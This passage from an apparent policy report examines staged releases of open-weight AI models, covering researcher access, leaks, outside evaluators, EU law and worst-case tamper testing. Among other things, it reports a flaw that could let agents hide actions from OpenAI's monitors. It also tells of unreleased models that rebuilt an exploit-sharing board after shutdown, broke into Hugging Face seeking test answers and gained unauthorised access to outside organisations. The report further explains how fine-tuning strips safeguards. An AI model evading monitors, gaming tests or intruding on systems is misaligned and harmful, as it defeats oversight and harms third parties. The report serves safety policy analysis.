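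### Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic dealt with a similar problem by keeping the weights private and limiting who could use the hosted model. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues call the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave trusted defenders access through its Project Glasswing programme so they could search critical software for flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

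The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The number repaired would better measure how much safer the software became, since attackers can still exploit a flaw that has been found but not fixed.

Defenders working with Anthropic had over four months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, whereas Z.ai's partners had about two weeks. The Straits Times reported that in later tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos on ExploitBench, however.

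Mythos Preview also differs from the other cases because its gated release had no date for a public download. Anthropic could still withdraw the model because it stayed hosted. A US government order took another of Anthropic's hosted models, Fable 5, offline for a time.

The gate disadvantaged defenders outside the programme. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have such tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. A 2026 incident gives this argument some support. When one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked the work.

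### Whether two weeks is enough

Two weeks is long enough to run many automated tests and fix an obvious fault in a safeguard, but it is short for an outside evaluation. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the weights came out. It released its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after that model was published. If Z.ai had wanted a comparable assessment before deciding, it would have needed to give evaluators access earlier or wait longer.

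Repairing software takes longer still. Someone first has to check that a reported flaw is real. An earlier article, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), reports that CyberGym's search for new flaws produced 759 crashes, which manual checks reduced to nine confirmed flaws. Maintainers then have to write, test and publish a repair, and users have to install it.

Z.ai had started on this before the launch. On the day it announced GLM-5.3, it opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). That is about nine per project, and volunteers maintain many such projects. Z.ai considered over 1,000 of the vulnerabilities critical or high-severity, according to Axios.

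Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker repairs it in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the repair. Under the 90-day limit, makers would have had until 12 November to repair a flaw that one of Z.ai's partners reported on 14 August, but the weights were public about eleven weeks before that deadline. Two weeks is therefore enough for defenders to find problems and begin the most urgent repairs, but not to protect most of the people who use the software.

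A much longer delay is useful only if nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the early and mid-2025 open-weight models it tested. Open-weight models also overtake one another quickly. The best published ExploitBench score among GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in about ten weeks. If Z.ai had waited 90 days, a rival might have published a similar model first. Z.ai could not have known this in August, when analysts had just misjudged the timing of Kimi K3 by about half a year.

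These two considerations conflict, and a single fixed period handles them badly. A developer could instead set a period of weeks for testing and a separate period of months for repairs. It could agree with defenders on a list of widely used software, such as operating systems and web servers, and withhold the weights until that software has repairs for the critical flaws the model finds. It could also set a deadline for reviewing the decision, and review it earlier if another developer publishes comparable weights. That plan would lose more sales than Z.ai's, because some buyers want the weights now and will choose a rival's model.

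### Safety stage or marketing delay

Developers often offer hosted access before publishing weights, even when they give no safety reason. On 14 June 2026, for example, customers could use GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's coding subscription, but its weights were not yet on Hugging Face, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). The weights came out two days later. The gap for Kimi K3 was 11 days, at most a few days shorter than a delay that Z.ai described as a safety measure. The length of a delay is therefore weak evidence of its purpose.

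Money is one ordinary reason to wait. While the weights are private, only the developer can sell the model or license others to do so. Competing hosts can appear soon after release, as they did with Kimi K3. Z.ai had reason to want this revenue, since Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea, quoted in eWeek, described the company as being on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing". A warning that a model is dangerously capable is also good publicity, and critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity this way with GPT-2. Z.ai's shares nevertheless fell 3.6% on the day of its announcement, according to KrASIA.

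A delay can serve both purposes, so someone judging a release should look at what the developer committed to and what it did with the time. Before the stage begins, the developer should state in writing the question the stage is meant to answer, the names or at least the number of testers, and a result that would postpone publication. Afterwards, it should report the findings, the changes it made, and test scores from before and after those changes. Some findings would help attackers and need to stay private, but the developer can still report how many serious problems the testers found and how many remain.

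Z.ai's release meets some of these criteria. It named a specific danger, published benchmark scores that made its own model look risky, and gave outside partners access first. But it announced the publication date together with the tests and did not say publicly what result would change that date. The model card contains no findings from the partners. OpenAI's July 2025 delay looks more like a safety stage, because the company gave up a launch date without setting another, had no hosted version to sell, and published its test results. Moonshot's 11 days look like an ordinary product schedule.

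None of these four open-weight releases ended with the developer deciding to keep the weights private, whereas about 30% of drugs don't advance past Phase 1. This comparison is somewhat unfair to AI developers, because a company that tests a model and decides against publishing it may never disclose that it had planned to.

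## Giving researchers access before the public

Outside testers can find only the problems their access lets them look for, so a developer has to decide what access to give them as well as when.

Researchers get access to a model to answer questions about it, rather than for general use as in a public deployment. That purpose should determine who gets access, on what terms and for how long. Researchers are named people who have signed an agreement, for instance to keep a flaw secret until the developer fixes it and not to build products on the model. Most public users are unknown to the developer and have only accepted standard terms. Research access ends when the study does, or sooner if the developer closes the account. A public service normally has no planned end, and closing it hurts customers who have come to depend on it.

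### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What the researcher gets | What it is good for | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted access | Answers to requests | Studying behaviour, bias and simple ways around the safeguards | The developer closes the account |
| Deeper hosted access | Versions without safeguards, the model's full reasoning, sometimes fine-tuning or internal measurements | Measuring what the model can do when it doesn't refuse; some fine-tuning and interpretability studies | The developer closes the account |
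| Work on the developer's premises | Code, training records, earlier versions of the model, conversations with staff | Checking how the developer trains and monitors its models | The researcher hands back the laptop and the pass |
| Download under agreement | The weights file | Any fine-tuning or interpretability study the researcher can afford to run | The researcher promises to delete the file |

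Researchers can study what a model tells people through a chat window, but they need more access for interpretability and fine-tuning studies. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Researchers record the intermediate numbers while the model processes a text, alter some of them and see whether the answer changes. Fine-tuning studies include measuring how many training examples it takes to undo a model's refusals.

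Deeper hosted access can cover some of this. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought. The chain of thought is the text in which the model reasons before answering. The railfree version matters because a tester who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model is able to do the task.

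Fine-tuning APIs also give researchers deeper hosted access. Casper and colleagues note that researchers used them in several studies of tampering. But the host chooses which training methods to offer, can reject harmful examples and sees everything the researcher tries. Researchers can also do interpretability work remotely through the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US academic project that runs large open-weight models on shared computers and lets researchers read and change the models' internal activity. A developer could build something similar for a model it has not yet published.

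Researchers working on the developer's premises can examine the company as well as the model. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI escorted the researchers and lent them devices that never left the building. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The flaw was in OpenAI's internal software, so nobody could have found it through a chat window.

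Researchers have the most freedom when they can download the model's weights. They can use any method without the developer watching, and other teams can repeat the work years later on exactly the same model. But researchers can make most of the same measurements on the developer's machines if the developer supplies enough computing power and doesn't restrict their methods. Before public release, a download therefore mainly adds independence and convenience, while the developer loses control over the file.

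Researchers need information about a model and time to test it, as well as deep enough access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), who proposed the division into black-box, grey-box and white-box access, treat information and time as separate from depth of access. A tester with the full weights, no documentation and three days may learn less than one with an API and two months. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not define the term.

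### When a research copy leaks

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters, and invited researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry to apply for access. The weights leaked on 4chan about a week later.

Meta asked websites to remove copies and links but maintained that its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. In June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta asking how it had assessed the risks. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

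Nobody has publicly traced a major harm to the LLaMA leak, and many researchers whom Meta had not approved did useful work with the model. But LLaMA was weak by today's standards, so this is poor evidence about what would happen if a stronger model leaked.

A similar leak happened in January 2024, when a model called miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had watermarked the copy. A watermark can help a developer identify who leaked a file, which may deter some recipients, but it cannot undo the leak.

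The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others. With 10 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 100, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A developer that still wants the option of not publishing should therefore send the weights to very few researchers, if any, and give the rest hosted access.

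### Who chooses the researchers

The developer usually vets applicants. It may check who they are, where they work, what they want to study and whether they can keep the material secure. The checks range from thorough to nominal. On Hugging Face, a developer can review each request for a gated model by hand or have the site approve everyone automatically.

Even a government's access to a model can depend on the company's decision. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without obtaining access, while the UK's AISI had been able to test it. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model.

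Critics object that this lets developers favour testers who are friendly or hope for more work, and turn away those most likely to embarrass them. The companies' control over publication makes the problem worse. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before it was published. After working on OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

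Anthropic and OpenAI both announced broader arrangements in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

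In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, Transluce studies model behaviour and how to evaluate it, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor and host | Task | Publication rights |
|---|---|---|
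| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Needs no approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Over four months, assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
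| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | Publishes independently, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Over six weeks, examine the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Use interpretability to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |

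OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the agreements fall short. The assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not pre-approved. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

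Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

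Evaluators chosen by a company can still report unwelcome findings, as METR and Redwood did when they found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. The right to publish therefore matters more than who chose the evaluators. Anthropic's terms for METR are the strongest of these, because readers can at least learn that METR objects to a redaction. But Anthropic gives its other evaluators weaker publication rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of the company's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

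None of these embedded assessments addresses whether a model's weights are safe to publish. The nearest precedent is METR's review of the tests behind gpt-oss. METR (2025) examined OpenAI's methods and reasoning and recommended changes, but the review did not replace independent experiments on the model. Because OpenAI considered drafts confidential, it later had METR delete a comparison of the draft and published versions of the company's paper. METR said its conclusions did not change.

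For open-weight models, the choice of critics matters most before release, because anything uninvited critics find afterwards comes too late to stop publication. Toh and Jain propose that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, set the conditions for access. Developers could move in that direction now by letting such a body nominate some of their testers.

### How approval regimes treat research use

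Drug companies choose and pay the doctors who run their trials. The main difference between drugs and AI is that officials and ethics boards can check the work in drug trials. An ethics board oversees the treatment of participants, doctors disclose their financial interests in the company, and the FDA can inspect the doctors' records and bar those who break the rules.

Participants in drug trials normally have to give informed consent. Consent works poorly for model weights because the people at risk are usually not the researchers using the model. A company whose website an AI agent attacks has not agreed to be part of a study. Researchers can get consent from someone who volunteers a computer network for a test, but not from everyone who could be harmed if the weights leaked.

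The rules on record-keeping carry over better. A drug company must record where it sends each batch, doctors must record how much each participant receives, and the company must ensure that unused supplies are returned or safely disposed of. A developer can keep a similar register of recipients and put a different watermark in each copy of the weights. But it cannot verify that a recipient has deleted the file, so the register helps the developer trace a leak but not end access.

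US rules also bar a company from promoting an investigational drug as safe or effective for the use under study, selling it commercially or test-marketing it. The company needs written FDA permission to charge trial participants, must show among other things that it could not run the trial without charging, and may recover only its direct costs. Makers of investigational medical devices may charge only enough to recover their manufacturing, research, development and handling costs. Neither kind of company may unduly prolong a study once it has the evidence to apply for approval. AI developers face no such general rules and can run a paid "research preview" for years.

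*The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, an opinion piece in RealClearHealth, describes a proposal to let some lower-risk early drug trials start through a lighter notification process. The FDA wants this partly because companies have moved early research to China and Australia. AI developers could likewise argue that heavy rules for research access would drive research abroad. The FDA's proposal would change how trials start but would not let companies sell unapproved drugs.

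Some patients can get an unapproved drug outside a trial through "expanded access". The patient must have a serious or life-threatening condition and no satisfactory alternative. The FDA must find that the potential benefit justifies the risk and that supplying the drug won't interfere with trials. The company must also agree, since the agency can't force it to supply the drug. The FDA allows nearly all the requests it receives.

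Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to defenders of critical software resembles expanded access to an unapproved drug more than a clinical trial, because its main purpose was to help people with an urgent need and learning about the model was secondary. Developers should label such programmes honestly, because defenders repairing software are not systematically testing whether the model is safe to publish.

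EU law on genetically modified organisms separates research from marketing more strictly. A developer needs separate marketing consent even to sell material derived from a trial crop. The directive defines placing an organism on the market as making it available to third parties, whether or not they pay. If the same rules applied to model weights, permission for a research stage would not cover an open download, even a free one.

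### The EU AI Act's research exemption

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, but it does not require a permit for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service, though the Act still covers testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

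These exemptions no longer apply once a system reaches the market, even if it came out of research, according to a recital of the AI Act reproduced on the AI Act Explorer website. Supplying a model for free in the course of a commercial activity can count as placing it on the market, so the word "research" in a licence gives little legal protection. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that even academics who post their work on GitHub or Hugging Face alongside a paper may fall under the Act.

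In 2026, a dispute began over what happens when a test goes wrong. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters describes how copies of an unreleased OpenAI model turned an internal software tool into a message board for sharing exploits. OpenAI shut the board down, but a model still running rebuilt it within two days. The sharing resumed and eventually led to a break-in at Hugging Face, where the model was looking for test answers. During other tests, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

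Küsters argues that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because the duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market and this model was unreleased. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, also told Euronews that the Act does not apply to development and testing. Scannell thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having entered service. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report the break-in, but warns that similar incidents in future may not be reportable.

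The European Commission says developers of advanced models must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). An unnamed official gave Euronews a narrower account, quoted by Bot Mutiny, in which the Commission will not enforce the AI Act during testing but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the agent escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

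The official's test is sensible policy, but it is hard to find in Article 2(8), which depends on whether the developer has released the model rather than whether it has done damage. The exception for real-world testing may not support the test either, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these models to attack outsiders. The Commission's case is stronger if the developer later releases the model in the EU, because the duties to assess and reduce risk then apply and arguably cover its training as well. Apollo Research argues that the Act can also apply once a company uses a system internally or someone in the EU uses its output.

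By 6 December 2026, the European Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information and was still assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The requests are not findings that either company broke the law.

Other approval regimes require testers to report accidents too. A company running a drug trial must tell the FDA within seven days of learning about an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that its drug may have caused. Küsters notes that aviation investigators examine accidents involving test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft. An AI developer can likewise require researchers with early access to a model to report any escape, leak or contact with an outside system, whether or not the AI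 Act obliges the developer to report it.

### A checklist for "research" releases

1. Does someone check each applicant against stated conditions? If everyone who fills in a form gets access, the release is public deployment.
2. Can users build the model into products or offer it to their own customers? If so, the public can use it through them, however carefully the developer vetted them.
3. Is there a written research question, an end date and someone responsible for reporting the answer? Without these, the release is probably an early product launch.
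4. Does the developer advertise the model or charge more than it costs to support the study? Moonshot's 11 days of hosted sales before it published Kimi K3 were public deployment, even though the weights were still private.
5. Can the developer end all access by itself, without relying on anyone to delete a file? If it can't, it should apply the same safety standard as for an open download, even if every recipient is a researcher.
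6. Can the developer account for every copy? Once a copy is circulating freely, the weights are public in practice, as LLaMA's were within about a week.
7. Can the researchers publish an unfavourable finding, and could that finding postpone the next stage? If neither is true, the release may still be research, but it provides little protection to the public.
8. Is the developer supplying the model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge? If so, it should assume that the research exemption does not apply and get legal advice before the release.

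## Testing weights before they are published

Testers must decide which version of a model to test before publication. Developers of earlier open-weight models typically asked the version they planned to publish for dangerous help and reported how often it refused. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this method is flawed because a determined attacker will alter the model first.

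### Why testing the published version is not enough

Refusals can hide a model's capabilities. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested models on hacking and biology tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks, so SaferAI could measure its capabilities.

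A test result also applies only to the exact weights that were tested. Toh and Jain observe that people can turn a model that passed its tests into any number of modified versions that would have failed, and that no procedure exists for checking these versions before people use them. Others then modify those versions, so the models in use differ even more from the one the developer tested.

Worst-case testing measures what a model can do after a capable adversary has modified it. The developer removes the refusals from a copy of the model, trains it further in a dangerous subject, gives it useful tools and tests it. Tse and colleagues consider this a necessary step before an open-weight release. They divide possible attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to an AI developer's. The test has to assume an attacker from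 one of the stronger groups, even if few such attackers exist, because anyone can run the modified versions they post.

An ordinary test shows the minimum that attackers could get out of a model. A worst-case test comes closer to the maximum but can still underestimate it, because someone else may train the model better than the developer did. Training methods also improve after the weights are published, so a 2025 result may understate what an attacker could do with the same weights in 2027.

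*The Safety Gap Toolkit* defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with and without its safeguards. In experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap widened with size. Testing the published version with its safeguards intact is therefore likely to understate dangerous capabilities most for the largest models, which are also the most concerning.

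### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect training data and a computing budget of over a million dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers worked on a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model. They made one copy that hardly ever refused requests and two that were as capable as possible, one in biology and the other in hacking. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI systems, because they thought gpt-oss was far below the company's threshold for it.

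They then compared the copies with three kinds of baseline:

- Open-weight models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.
- OpenAI's own closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.
- Human experts, on the biology tests that had such a baseline.

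The biology results show why testing modified copies mattered. On a set of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version with its refusals intact scored zero because it would not answer. The modified version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. But it stayed below the experts' 54% at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

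Across the four main biology tests, the modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. In further tests with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models. But on most of the main tests, an existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk.

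OpenAI did not modify the rival models in the same way. Doing so would probably have raised their scores, so the comparison may overstate how much gpt-oss added.

Extra training helped much less with hacking. The researchers used 264 problems from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a system to find hidden text. On professional-level problems, the trained copy did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tried five simulated networks, and no model, including o3, completed any of them without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a hacking task, so removing refusals did not improve its performance. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or giving up on promising approaches too early.

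An attacker can try more than once, so the researchers also estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional problems, and arrived at about 367. That many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching a copy of a program for flaws, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and decided that the modified model did not reach "High" in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

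METR reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI reported adopting. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the six most urgent. For example, OpenAI corrected a test of laboratory procedures that had overstated the models' scores, and reran all the models on it. This test was important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline.

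The remaining urgent recommendation was to state clearly what result would count as "High". OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss resembled o3, but not how close either model came to the "High" threshold.

OpenAI also kept the review narrow. It accepted only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or the possibility that a well-meaning company would retrain the model heavily for biology and publish the result.

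### The UK and US test of Kimi K3

The British and American government institutes, AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability while Moonshot still had the only copy of the weights. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

The first test was ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks each use a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages. The model gets credit for each stage of an attack it completes, and the last stage is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the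 exact ExploitBench percentages.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken to the last stage | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the leading closed models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

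With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, at 95% confidence. If that rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, as long as nobody notices the failures.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in either test. The institutes switched off the host's safeguards on the American models to measure the models' full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the scores understate how useful Kimi K3 is to criminals compared with the American models they can use.

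UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary and list several limitations. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they ran only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route for the attack. Completing the attack shows that the model can attack small, poorly defended networks, but a well-defended company would be harder to attack.

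The test may also have understated the danger, because the published assessment describes no attempt to train Kimi K3 further. The model already attempted attacks, so removing refusals would have added little, but extra training could have made it more capable. Extra training barely helped gpt-oss. However, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, but the difference shows how much ability a test of the published version can miss.

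### How common such tests are

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the US research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly test open-weight models with methods designed for closed models, which do not account for the distinct risks of publishing weights. To address this, they propose four testing standards, which they call "proportional evaluation". They then checked 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

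This finding is about testing, so it doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous. It also matters less for weak models. Tse and colleagues would ask for only simplified tests of a model well below the frontier, but for the most intensive tests, with outside audits, of an open-weight model that surpassed the best closed models.

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported training it to be dangerous as a test before release. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes worst-case testing as uncommon, but it cites the RAND review and Casper's paper for this, and Casper worked on both sources.

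No one has settled how to do the tests, either. Casper and colleagues list several kinds of modification that researchers have rarely tried against safeguards designed to resist tampering, and trying every combination would cost too much. Testers can also describe the same model differently. GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's tests, whereas CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". Both may be right about the tasks they chose, but someone deciding whether to publish a model needs to know which tasks matter.

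### Whether safeguards survive modification

Most safeguards inside the weights have so far not been hard to remove, which makes the results of a worst-case test more alarming. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five with defences designed to resist tampering. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74 while lowering the model's result on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than 10%.

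These models are small by current standards, and the score measures how the model answers, not whether anyone could use the answer to do harm. A small model may comply with a request for weapon-making instructions but give useless ones. The result is still evidence against relying on refusals as a safeguard, because even the purpose-built defences failed.

The inventors of a safeguard often report much better results than other teams get. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attacked such defences, the best resisted for only several hundred training steps (small adjustments of the weights). Ordinary safety training and unlearning failed within dozens of steps. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which as few as ten examples unrelated to the suppressed knowledge restored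 it.

Filtering the training data has worked better. Some filtered models have withstood thousands of steps of further training. One team's filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for removing a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or general habits such as refusing harmful requests. Nobody yet knows whether it can work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

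The disappointing result for filtering in gpt-oss came from a fairly mild version, in which OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology-related training data. OpenAI then trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without this reduction, to stop refusing requests. The two did about equally well on biology tests. A model may still learn from half of a very large collection most of what it would learn from all of it, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of removing nearly all the hazardous material.

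Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle for an attacker, but researchers don't know how much bigger. A developer estimating the worst case should therefore assume that refusals will disappear, and count on filtering only if an outside team has tried and failed to restore the filtered-out knowledge.

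### How this compares with a drug trial

A drug company tests the product it intends to sell, and patients can't redesign the tablet afterwards. An AI developer can also keep its own model unchanged between testing and release. If it makes an important change to the training, the tools or the form of release, Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests. But the developer can't retest versions that other people make later, so it has to guess what they will make and test that instead.

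Before a trial starts, drug companies also write down who will take part, what they will measure and what would count as success. This makes it harder to pick the most flattering measure once the results are in. Zhang proposes a similar plan for AI tests. Before testing, the developer would describe the assumed attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI did part of this for gpt-oss by stating the assumed attacker's skills and budget in the published study.

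A drug trial can count deaths or heart attacks, but nobody can ethically measure how many biological weapons a model helps people build. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless tasks that resemble difficult steps in building such weapons. Drug researchers also use substitute measures, such as blood pressure, but they have evidence linking the best of these to the illness. No comparable evidence links a score on a biology benchmark to an attack.

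The closest AI equivalent of a drug trial is a human uplift trial. Researchers give one group of people the model and another group only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare how well they do a task. This directly measures the model's effect on people, but it takes longer than a benchmark, and researchers still have to use a harmless task.

A benchmark can also miss an ability because nobody thought to test for it. In October 2026, about two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the model had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

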